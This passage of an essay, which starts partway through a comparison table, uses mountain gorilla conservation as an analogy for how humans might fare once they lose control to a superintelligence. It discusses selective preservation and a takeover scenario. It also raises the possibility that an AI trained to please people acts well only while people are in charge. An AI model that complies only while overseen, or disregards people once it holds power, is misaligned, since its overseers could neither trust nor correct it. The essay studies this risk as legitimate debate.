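| Habitat | Two separate forests, 784 square kilometres in all | Main area down from 15,870 square kilometres in 1959 to about 9,000 by 2015 |
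| Control over their future | None | None |

There are more mountain gorillas now than in the 1980s, but they have not regained their lost land. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* describes their two forests as small, isolated fragments surrounded by dense human populations. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) reports that the forest available to them isn't growing along with their numbers. Residents near one of the parks are planting trees for firewood and medicine so that they have less need to cut down the gorillas' trees, but this doesn't extend the gorillas' forest beyond the boundary people set.

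The gorillas also depend on people continuing to choose to protect them. Senckenberg warns that their recent gains could quickly disappear without sustained protection. Gorillas can't sign an agreement or object if a government cuts the rangers' pay. People who had lost control to a superintelligence might be able to object, but they couldn't make it listen.

A gorilla may not care who manages its forest, but most people want a say in how they live, so they would probably mind being managed by a superintelligence more. Somebody could be healthy, well fed and certain to survive under a superintelligence and still have lost that say, which is important to them.

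### Choosing what to preserve

People protect nature selectively. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people campaign for pandas, while less appealing animals such as the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

People might also change some of the species they kept. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause terrible pain as they eat the flesh. With good enough technology, many people would probably want to alter the flies to prevent this. If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI with its own urge to preserve humanity might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent and produce people without loneliness, or without music. The book's main objection, though, is that an AI probably won't have a humanlike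 urge to preserve anything.

People are selective even about which mountain gorillas they protect. Guards and vets went to the groups that people had accustomed to visits from tourists or researchers, and those groups grew while wilder ones declined. By 2011 about 70% of the gorillas in the Virunga mountains were used to people. This familiarity probably saved many of them, but it also changed how they lived to suit their protectors.

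Christiano suggests that an AI might give some weight to what existing people want, which would be better for them than being conserved as specimens. An AI like that would not remove music from people who wanted to keep it. The treatment of apes offers little evidence for this kind of care, since nobody asks gorillas what they want. Better evidence might come from AI, because developers already train their systems to do what people ask. It is unclear whether that training would give a superintelligence lasting concern for people, or only a habit of pleasing them while people were in charge.

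Apes have survived because enough people value them and because most people give up very little by sparing them. Neither reason depends on apes being useful. Both could also apply to a superintelligence, and sparing people would take a smaller share of its resources as it expanded. But if it placed no value on people, it would have no reason to give up even one part in two billion of those resources for them.
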